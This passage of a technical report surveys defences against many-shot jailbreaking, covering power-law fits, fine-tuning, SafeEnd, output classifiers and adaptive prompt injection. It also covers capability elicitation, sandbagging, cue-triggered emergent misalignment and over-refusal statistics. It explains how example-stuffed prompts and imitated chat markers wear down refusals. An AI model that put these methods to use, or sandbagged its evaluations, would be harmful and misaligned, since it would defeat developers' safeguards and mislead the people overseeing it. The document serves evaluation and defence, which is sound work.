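A defence that keeps a model refusing after 50 harmful examples may fail after 500. Evaluators cannot test every number of examples, and context windows keep growing, so they also need to know how a defence changes the power-law curve given earlier, NLL(n) = C n^(−a) + F. A defence can raise the intercept C, reduce the exponent a, or raise the floor F.

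### Intercept, exponent and floor

The invented figures below compare three defences with an undefended model for which C = 8, a = 0.5 and F = 0. Each entry is the probability of one particular harmful answer.

| Defence | 1 example | 64 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 37% | 88% | 97% |
| Intercept doubled to 16 | 0.00001% | 14% | 78% | 94% |
| Exponent halved to 0.25 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 37% | 61% |
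| Floor raised to 2 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 12% | 13% |

Doubling the intercept looks like the best of the three defences with one example, where it makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times rarer, but it is the worst by 64 examples. It only multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, in this case by four. Halving the exponent delays the rise for much longer, but the probability still climbs towards 100%. Only a higher floor or an exponent of zero sets a limit that holds for any number of examples. A floor of 2 keeps the probability below e^(−2), or 13.5%.

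A short test can easily fail to distinguish a smaller exponent from a higher floor. At 64 examples, these two defences allow the harmful answer 5.9% and 5.0% of the time, and the difference becomes obvious only with far more examples.

### Safety training raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues applied this test at successive stages of training, covering supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and is rewarded for the better ones. Both methods raised the intercept, so harmful answers became rarer in short prompts, but neither reduced the exponent or significantly changed the floor.

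Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, as changing the temperature does. That alone could raise the NLL of a harmful answer. To check this, the insult test was measured at six temperatures. The best temperature lowered the NLL, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

They then trained models specifically against many-shot prompts. The supervised training data had one to ten examples per prompt, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and the target response was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept rose again and the exponent was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten examples gave the same result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. Using these attacks for up to half of the training prompts did not qualitatively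 change the result.

This is good evidence that training on short attacks does not protect a model against long ones. It is weaker evidence about training on prompts with hundreds of examples, which Anil and colleagues did not try. They also leave open the possibility that a different kind of training would work better.

Some of the rise in the intercept may not be a gain in safety. The NLL of harmless reference answers also rose during reinforcement learning, probably because the model had begun to word its answers differently. Harmful reference answers could have become less likely for the same reason. An evaluator should therefore measure the NLL of both kinds of answer, and be suspicious of a defence that raises both by similar amounts.

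The supervised training may also have had a drawback. After enough of it, harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned what those answers look like, which left the examples nothing to add. If so, the drawback is small. But the same result would appear if the model had become worse at learning from examples in general. A test on familiar kinds of answer can't distinguish these explanations, but a classification task with labels the model cannot guess would.

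### When a higher intercept is enough

A defence for a model with a limited context window only has to work up to the longest prompt the service accepts. Anil and colleagues concede that raising the intercept might be enough for such a model, because a modest rise can greatly increase the number of examples needed for an attack to succeed.

Their longest prompts of harmful requests had 205 examples in nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. A window of 1 million tokens fits about 2,900 examples of that length, 14 times as many. If the floor is zero and the exponent is 0.1, raising the intercept by 30% multiplies the number of examples needed by 14. If the exponent is 0.5, the same increase requires an intercept nearly four times as high.

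When the exponent is small, a slight change in the intercept greatly changes the number of examples an attack needs, so this defence is easy to undo. With an exponent of 0.1, lowering the intercept by 23% cancels the whole gain. Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another technique could reduce the number of examples needed, which is why they doubt that a higher intercept is a long-term solution. Short examples are also a problem because many more of them fit in the same context window.

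A developer could also limit prompt length. This works against long attacks by definition, but it prevents useful in-context learning, such as teaching a model the many labels of Banking77.

### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

The Bayesian law has rough counterparts to these three parameters. The prior acts like the intercept, the efficiency helps set the speed of learning, and the probability of the answer under the target task sets the curve's final level. If safety training only lowers the prior, enough examples will bring the behaviour back.

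Arora and colleagues tested this by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned version (Instruct). They used six datasets: two of ordinary reasoning questions, three of yes/no personality questions, and one of harmful requests. For each dataset and model, they built 50 prompts that filled a window of about 8,000 tokens, then discarded the last tenth of each because many models perform worse there. For harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed phrase that opens a compliant answer, which takes much less work than grading whole responses.

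Instruct had a lower prior for all four unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the fitted law still became almost certain that the unsafe task was the one in the prompt. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". Their other fitted parameters don't support so clean a division:

| Dataset | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | Final probability, Base | Final probability, Instruct |
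|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover both answers that show the trait and answers that don't. On the personality questions, Instruct had a lower efficiency than Base but ended much closer to certainty, so enough examples could make it adopt a bad personality more completely than Base did. On harmful requests, the final probability fell from 85% to 39%, equivalent to a rise in the floor from 0.17 to 0.94.

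That would limit the effect of examples, but the evidence for it is weak. Instruct may begin its compliant answers with different words. The fitted parameters can also compensate for one another, so a difference in one means little on its own. And Instruct differs from Base in all the training that made it an assistant, of which safety training is only a part. The comparison does show that this training failed to stop examples from bringing back unsafe behaviour, but not that it left everything except the prior unchanged.

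Much heavier training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues also fine-tuned their small models on only one of the five processes that had generated the original synthetic data. With enough fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that process, and the models became worse at predicting the other four. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed what the models had learned about every process and even lowered the probability of correct answers for the one it was supposed to favour.

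### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

One defence has reduced the exponent in published tests. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate response, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences that the model had to continue from examples.

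Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with input sanitisation. Chat models use special markers to show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A company that hosts a model can delete these markers from whatever a user submits, so that an invented conversation looks less like a real one. The researchers assumed attackers would respond by imitating the markers in ordinary text, and included such prompts in training and testing.

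The table gives the change in the logarithm of the NLL each time the number of examples doubles. A negative value means examples make the inappropriate answer more likely, and zero means they have no effect.

| Test data | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
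| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

With fine-tuning, three of the four curves became flat or sloped slightly in the model's favour. The exception, oddly, was the dataset that supplied the harmful requests used in training. When the model wrote full responses to the longest attacks, which had 28 or 48 examples, fine-tuning eliminated almost all the inappropriate ones. Sanitisation alone did so on three of the four datasets.

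These results seem to contradict those of Anil and colleagues, but only Anil and colleagues tested their model on attacks longer than those it had trained on. They trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful requests and 65 of insults, and tested on up to 48, so the curve might fall again beyond the training range. Training one model on up to ten examples and another on up to 50, then testing both at 200, would show whether the method or the range explains the disagreement.

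Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on the first source of harmful requests at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran models from the Llama 3.1 family at 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of the projected length would easily fit. The projection is also rough. It assumes that failures begin when the average NLL per token falls to about 1, but the untuned model with sanitisation was already slightly below that at 48 examples and still answered almost everything appropriately.

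The measured side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer than before of 200 OR-Bench requests that look harmful but aren't, and it refused 200 toxic requests at least as often. Ackerman and Panickssery also report that it kept its ability to learn from harmless examples. They tested this with a task that had no instructions, so the model had to work out from up to 64 examples how to relabel a string of ones and zeros. This is a fair test of learning a neutral rule, but it doesn't show whether the model would still adopt an unusual tone or character that a user legitimately wants, which is closer to the kind of learning the defence suppresses.

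### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Developers can also defend a model without training it, by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this on Claude 2.0 with 256 harmful questions. The first put 20 questions with refusals before the attack. With 205 harmful examples, it lowered the rate of harmful responses only from 61% to 54%. That difference could be due to chance, although the rate also fell slightly at the other attack lengths. The second put a warning before the attack and a reminder after the question, and lowered the rate to 2%.

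Anil and colleagues attribute these figures to the deception category in one place and to all categories in another. The second is more likely, because the rate without a defence at 205 examples was 73% for deception but averaged 59% across the four categories, and the average is much closer to 61%.

The warning kept the rate low at every length from 8 to 205 examples. It may have flattened the curve, or it may only have raised the intercept, which would delay the rise. Without any defence, the average rate was also about 2% at 16 examples. If the warning multiplied the number of examples needed by 13, the rate at 205 would still be only about 2%, but it would rise steeply after that. Measuring log-probabilities or testing longer prompts would show which explanation is right.

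The warning's effect on usefulness is unknown, because Anil and colleagues leave the trade-off between safety and usefulness to future work. Text that invites a model to refuse could plausibly make it refuse harmless requests too. In the agent tests described earlier, 20 refusal examples led Llama 3.1 8B to refuse nearly 15% of legitimate tasks. Adding more refusal examples to match a longer attack would probably make this worse, and Anil and colleagues consider it impractical anyway.

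### A single safety example after the question

Refusal examples work much better at the end of the prompt. Chen and colleagues propose a defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's question, consisting of a harmful request and a refusal. They compared it with several other defences:

- Refusal examples: ten refusals added to the prompt.
- Goal Prioritization: the model writes five candidate responses and ranks them.
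- MTSA and MUSE: two methods from 2025 that fine-tune the model on conversations of several turns.

The table shows the percentage of successful many-shot attacks on requests from HarmBench.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Refusal examples | 55.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
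| MTSA | 28.0 | 16.5 | – | – |
| MUSE | 25.0 | 14.5 | – | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

SafeEnd did best on every model, though it lowered the attack success rate by only about 6 points on GPT-4o and Gemini, where few attacks succeeded even without a defence. It also cut the success rate to 0% on all four models for two attacks that build up over several turns. Chen and colleagues label the main results as using 32 examples, but in their separate test of attack length, the rate for Qwen2.5 is 22.0% at 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only at 256. The label may be wrong, so the table is more reliable for comparing defences than for measuring attack success at a particular length.

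In that length test, success rates with SafeEnd stayed at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 examples on Llama, Qwen2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. As with the warning, a low, flat rate could come from a curve that has shifted far to the right. Checking this would require prompts with thousands of examples or measurements of the NLL.

On Llama, the success rate fell from 58.0% with the safety example at the start of the prompt to 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen and colleagues argue that the example shifts the activations of the harmful question back towards refusal. But in a model that reads from left to right, text after the question cannot change the question's activations. A simpler explanation is that the model starts its answer immediately after reading a refusal. If so, SafeEnd doesn't support the theory that examples act like fine-tuning, though it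 may still be a useful defence.

Most of the side effects that Chen and colleagues measured were small. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused on two prompt sets designed to detect over-refusal.

| Model and prompts | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, XSTest | 9.0 | 9.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama, OKTest | 8.0 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5, XSTest | 19.3 | 19.7 | 25.6 |
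| Qwen2.5, OKTest | 1.6 | 3.2 | 11.6 |

SafeEnd lowered Llama's average score on seven benchmarks from 33.9 to 33.6, while MUSE lowered it to 32.1 and MTSA to 31.3. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples, and Goal Prioritization added 7.5 seconds.

None of these benchmarks measures how well a model learns from a long run of harmless examples, the ability SafeEnd seems most likely to damage. In a prompt that teaches a model to label messages, the last example before the answer would be a harmful request with a refusal instead of a message with its label. The model may then refuse or stop following the format. An evaluator can check this with any many-shot classification task.

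Chen and colleagues used an automatic grader, and they recommend including more adaptive adversaries in future work. Their attacks were not designed to defeat SafeEnd, so the low success rates are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Filters outside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter with two classifiers, one that reads the input and one that reads only the model's output as it is written. The output classifier is the one expected to stop many-shot jailbreaking.

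An output classifier's protection can hold as examples increase because the harmful examples never reach the classifier. If it misses 1% of harmful answers, users receive a harmful answer only 1% of the time, even when the examples make the model comply with every request. In the power law, the filter raises the floor to −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, without changing the model. This limit holds at any prompt length if the classifier does not miss more of the answers written after long prompts. Those answers may be worded differently, so evaluators have to measure the miss rate at each number of examples.

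*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system intended for everyday use. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, monitors every exchange, and a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 provides a second stage. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The tests covered jailbreaks in general, so this is only indirect evidence about many-shot prompts. Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples moved a model's activations on a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. A probe that relies on the difference between harmful and harmless requests could become less sensitive as examples are added, which is a reason to test it on many-shot prompts in particular.

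Filters don't change the prompt or the weights, so harmless examples work as before unless the filter blocks them. The newer system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Prompts with hundreds of examples may make up a tiny share of this traffic, so the system could block them much more often without visibly changing the overall rate.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker designs the attack around a known defence. The clearest measurements of how this interacts with length come from a neighbouring problem, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model reads for a user. *MINE* (2026) proposes a defence that requires no training and tests it on short and long documents. Against ordinary attacks on long documents, the hidden instructions succeeded at most 3.31% of the time. Against adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, the results were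 much worse:

| Defence | Accuracy, short | Attack success, short | Accuracy, long | Attack success, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 90.2% | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| Reminder | 40.1% | 61.1% | 2.7% | 98.3% |
| Sandwich | 80.0% | 16.3% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 6.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| MINE | 85.5% | 4.8% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

MINE worked well against adaptive attacks on short documents and ordinary attacks on long ones, but adaptive attacks on long documents raised the success rate to 23%. Testing length and adaptation separately would have missed this. The Reminder and Sandwich defences, which add instructions to the prompt, also did much worse on long documents. These attacks used hidden instructions rather than examples, so the rates do not apply to many-shot jailbreaking, but they are a good reason to distrust a prompt-based defence that has been tested only against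 fixed attacks.

INDIRECT-PIA stopped every attack, so it would rank first if defences were judged only by attack success rate. But it left the model answering only 6% of questions correctly on short documents.

### Running the comparison

To judge a defence, an evaluator measures the refusal curve from the previous section with and without the defence, using the same requests and examples. The longest prompts should approach the maximum length the service accepts. If the defence involved training, they should also contain several times as many examples as the training prompts did.

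For defences that change the weights or the prompt, log-probabilities show whether the intercept, exponent or floor has moved. Filters do not change the model's log-probabilities, so the evaluator has to sample responses and count those that get through. The defended curve is worth fitting twice, once with a floor of zero and once with the floor free to vary. If both fit about equally well, the data do not show that the floor is above zero, and the evaluator can safely claim only that the defence worked up to the longest prompt tested.

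The same set of runs should include a harmless task that the model can learn only from examples, with the defence switched on. Suppose 100 examples raise accuracy from 40% to 85% without the defence, but only from 40% to 60% with it. A zero-shot benchmark would show no loss of accuracy, although the defence has removed more than half of the gain from the examples. The evaluator should also count refusals on these harmless prompts at each number of examples, because a defence that reacts to long sequences of examples may block harmless ones too.

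## Why a score from a plain prompt can understate risk

If a model scores 5% on a test of a dangerous skill, its developer may conclude that it is safe to release. A short argument explains why that conclusion could be wrong:

1. The test shows what the model did with one prompt.
2. Users and attackers can try other prompts.
3. Some of those prompts produce better performance.
4. The score is therefore a lower bound on the performance that someone could reach.

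Let s(p) be the model's true success rate with prompt p. The best performance people can reach is the highest value of s(p) among the prompts available to them. If the plain prompt is one of these, the best performance is by definition at least as high as the plain prompt's success rate, even if every other prompt does worse. Evidence about other prompts shows whether the plain prompt's score understates the best performance, and by how much.

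In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this argument to dangerous capabilities. They say that a model's failure on a test is not strong evidence that it lacks a capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether the test has drawn out everything the model can do.

Failure after a thorough effort to elicit a skill is better evidence that a model lacks it than failure on a plain prompt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain skill. If a plain prompt would reveal the skill 30% of the time when the model has it, a failure only lowers that chance to 41%. If a thorough effort would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. However, evaluators seldom know these detection rates.

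### What a single score describes

The "one prompt" in the argument stands for everything the evaluator fixed, including the tools, the reasoning setting and the number of attempts. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, say a capability claim that omits these details is only a claim about a test configuration. They found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was on. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader of such an abstract could easily mistake a failure of one configuration for a limit of the technology.

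Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a better set-up.

A measured score also has sampling error. Five right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of 2% to 11%, so the data support a lower bound of 2%. This bound applies only to similar tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's score on a standard set of questions predicts its score on other questions from that set, while real tasks may allow approaches that the evaluators did not test.

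### Who can try other prompts

How many prompts people can try depends on their access. A customer who can only choose from a menu can try very few. Someone with direct access to the model can write anything that fits in the context window and try it thousands of times. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model.

Cost is often a weak barrier to attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. An attacker may need only one success, whereas evaluators pay much more in total because they run many attempts at each of many tasks.

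### Early estimates that better elicitation overturned

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta released in 2024, provides the clearest case of a score that was far too low. Two of its tests asked a model to exploit memory errors in small programs. The model received the source code and had to reply without any reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on one of these tests. Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

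Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, gave GPT-4 Turbo room to reason, a debugger, a way to run Python and up to 16 steps per attempt. They also repeated the original prompt for comparison.

| Test | Meta's score | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
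| Advanced memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

On the buffer overflow test, 20 attempts with the plain prompt reached only 0.20, so the gain clearly came from the tools and the room to reason. The gain on the other test had several causes. Glazunov and Brand used a more sensitive crash detector, which alone doubled the plain prompt's score from 0.16 to 0.32. The tools then added only 0.04 on a single attempt, and most of the remaining gain came from trying 20 times. Repeated attempts are a fair test of this skill, since an attacker can see whether a program has crashed.

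The wording of the prompt also affected scores. The original prompt doesn't state that the model has to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflow test, with tools and 20 attempts, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

These results overturned Meta's scores, but Meta's conclusion about risk may still have been right for the models of 2024. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

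AISI has since revised one of its estimates of hacking ability, which it measures by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length for the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours.

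A larger budget does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores on software, mathematics and hacking tasks kept rising well past the usual budgets, but every model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, levelled off within the usual range. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a budget adequate for one generation may be too small for the next.

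The effects of in-context examples vary just as much. They can lower a reasoning model's mathematics scores but greatly weaken another model's refusals. Evaluators therefore have to test, for each kind of task, whether a plain prompt understates performance and by how much.

### Scoring the questions a model refuses

Models often score low on dangerous subjects because they refuse to answer, and how an evaluator counts refusals can change the score more than the prompt does. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong answers and 75% when they are excluded.

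- If refusals count as wrong answers, the score is 45%. This is what a user who asks plainly would get.
- If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 75%. This describes only the questions the model attempted.
- If the evaluator treats the refused questions as unknown, the score lies between 45% and 85%, depending on how many of the 40 the model could have answered.

The 45% figure is a poor measure of ability because it counts refusals as inability. The 75% figure would be a good estimate for all 100 questions if the refusals were random, but models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Scoring only the answered questions also leaves very little data if the model refuses nearly everything. A model that refuses 90 questions and gets 9 of the other 10 right would score 90%. The range from 45% to 85% is the safest summary, but even 85%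 is not an upper limit on ability, because a better prompt might correct some of the 15 wrong answers.

Now suppose that the evaluator adds examples and the score, with refusals counted as wrong, rises to 57%. This could happen in two quite different ways:

| | Plain prompt | Examples reduce refusals | Examples improve answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Attempted | 60 | 80 | 60 |
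| Right | 45 | 57 | 57 |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 45% | 57% | 57% |
| Score on attempted questions | 75% | 71% | 95% |
| Range with refusals unknown | 45–85% | 57–77% | 57–97% |

If the examples reduce refusals, the model attempts 20 more questions and gets 12 of them right. It probably already had the ability to answer those 12. The score on attempted questions falls slightly because the model gets 60% of the new ones right, a lower rate than on the others. If it also got 60% of the 20 questions it still refuses right, that would add another 12 right answers, for a total of 69%. This is a rough estimate, since 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 78%.

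If the examples improve only the answers, the model still refuses the same 40 questions but now gets 57 of the other 60 right. The examples may have clarified the format or taught the model something. The 40 refused questions are still unmeasured, and if the model could answer them as accurately as the other 60, its true score would be 95%.

A developer who saw only the rise from 45% to 57% would not know which problem to work on. The examples may have weakened the model's refusals, in which case its safeguards need attention. Or the refusals may have held, and the developer had underestimated how well the model can answer the questions it doesn't refuse.

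When examples raise a score, the gain usually comes from both fewer refusals and fewer wrong answers. Examples can also make a model miss questions it previously got right. Evaluators can separate these effects by recording whether the model refused each question, got it wrong or got it right, with and without the examples, then counting how many questions moved from each category to another.

### Redwood Research's two purposes of elicitation

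Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how well a model might perform in a deployment. This is compatible with the lower-bound argument. A score by itself is only a lower bound on the performance people could get from a model. It becomes an upper bound on what a particular attacker could get if there is good reason to think the evaluators did at least as well as that attacker would.

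In what Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation, a red team, meaning testers who play the part of attackers, stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The main question is whether the team has more labour and skill than those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The contractors could not match everyone who works on open models, but they could use the same published methods as a lone attacker. As those methods improve, the developer can repeat the test and respond, if it has kept the model on its own secure servers.

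Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle but doubt that evaluators can meet its conditions. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out capabilities, and that a red team may not match a state with specialised expertise. If the weights are public, attackers have nearly the same advantages as evaluators. The reasoning is therefore strongest when the attackers are amateurs and the developer still controls the model. Even then, a test can't include a clever prompt that somebody publishes a month later, so it is important to repeat the test.

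Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to bound what a model might do if something in its deployment inputs "unlocks" dangerous behaviour, even if no person is trying to cause it. One worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test but not in use. Comparing the evaluators with human attackers doesn't help here, because the behaviour may depend on something neither group knows about. Redwood Research proposes testing with a substitute model, built to be at least as dangerous as the real one might be.

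In-context examples mainly serve the human-bounding purpose, because a user can write them and an evaluator who adds them to a test is standing in for that user. They can help with the other purpose if the evaluator takes them from realistic deployment material, such as long customer conversations, but this only tests the material the evaluator thought to include. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model that lacks part of a dangerous skill might learn it in context from what it reads during deployment.

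### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue from training

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report clear examples of behaviour that particular inputs trigger. They studied models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. They tried several common remedies, then tested the models on ordinary questions and on the same questions reworked to resemble the training data. The models mostly passed the ordinary test. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or extreme views.

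| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat responses | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat responses | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

For the mixture, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction doesn't mention harm, and a model without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when given it. The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned a fishing trip.

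The results vary in strength. GPT-4o showed no clear effect from the teaching data that affected GPT-4.1. The 0.41% in the last row is only about 10 of 2,400 answers, so the additional training seems to have removed nearly all the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler unless the test prompt included that instruction, in which case they nearly always did. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the models to take on the persona at substantial rates, although it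 means the opposite. In all these tests, the question also specified an answer format from the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data themselves, and they say that someone without this knowledge is unlikely to find them. A developer can at least add formats and topics from its own fine-tuning data to its standard tests, which an outside evaluator usually can't do.

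These cues reveal a tendency that training has already put into the weights, whereas in-context examples of bad behaviour may create the tendency within the prompt. In either case, a test with a plain prompt can make a model look safer than it is. However, Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, which they call a toy setting, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial model would behave this way.

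### When a test overstates risk

The lower-bound argument assumes that the successes are real and that people who might cause harm could achieve them too. If either assumption is false, a score can be too high, and further work on the prompt can increase the error.

Examples in a prompt can give away the answers to test questions. In the invented case above, the rise from 45 to 57 right answers on the same 60 questions would be weak evidence that the plain prompt understated the model's ability if 12 of those questions closely resembled the examples.

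Memorised solutions cause a similar problem. If a benchmark's answers were in the training data, a high score may reflect recall rather than problem-solving. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies which found that, in a single year, researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models they tested. That doesn't prove any company trained on them, but testing with newly written questions is a sensible check. Whether recall overstates the risk depends on the threat. A model that can only repeat a published solution is not much help with a new problem, but recall is enough if the danger lies in spreading the published information.

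Tasks can also have easy solutions that their designers did not intend. Glazunov and Brand found that some of the memory corruption programs in CyberSecEval 2 crashed on almost any input containing an unusual character. After they removed this flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score with tools and 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The benchmark had thus understated the model's ability with its plain prompt and overstated it with a flawed task. Its tasks were also simpler than real attacks, because every program contained a bug that the model could reach through ordinary input, whereas a large part of real security research is finding the right place to look.

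A test may also give the model help that no user could provide. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition they told the model whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. It is much less realistic for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, because a user who needs the answer has no answer key. Yet feedback helped most on that test and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues also ran every model on these benchmarks without feedback, so readers can use the condition that fits the threat.

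The same concern applies to prompts that take expertise to write. Suppose a specialist writes 50 worked solutions to problems in a dangerous field, and adding them to the prompt raises a model's score from 20% to 60%. Anyone who could write those solutions already has much of the skill, so 60% overstates what a novice could achieve by writing their own prompt. But if the specialist publishes the prompt, a novice can copy it. A model might also write the examples, as a helpful-only model did for much of the work on many-shot jailbreaking. Before dismissing a high score as unrealistic, an evaluator should therefore check whether an attacker could find or generate such a prompt.

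## Eliciting capability more completely

A test can show what an attacker could do with a model only if the evaluators elicit at least as much capability as the attacker would. Evaluators therefore need to find out why the model failed each task and decide which failures to correct. They also need to know which methods their access allows and when further work is no longer worthwhile.

### METR's 2024 procedure

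METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents do long tasks by themselves, published example guidelines for this work in 2024. They aim for a score that reflects what people could get from a model with a moderate amount of extra effort, without the evaluator having to make all of that effort. The procedure has five steps:

1. Do some basic elicitation. Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools, then give it room to reason, a command line and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model, use the one that scores highest.
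2. Run the model on a development set, read the failures and work on their most important causes. Continue until no spurious failures remain and you have dealt with every other major type, or with the top five if new types keep appearing.
3. Run the model on the test set, sort the failures into the three types below, and correct the spurious ones.
4. Check for overfitting and other warning signs.
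5. Explain in a report why each failed run failed, and declare that you know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

| Type of failure | What defines it | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on almost any task | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
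| Trade-off | A fix is easy here but may cause problems on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it like a spurious failure, or count it as a failure after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

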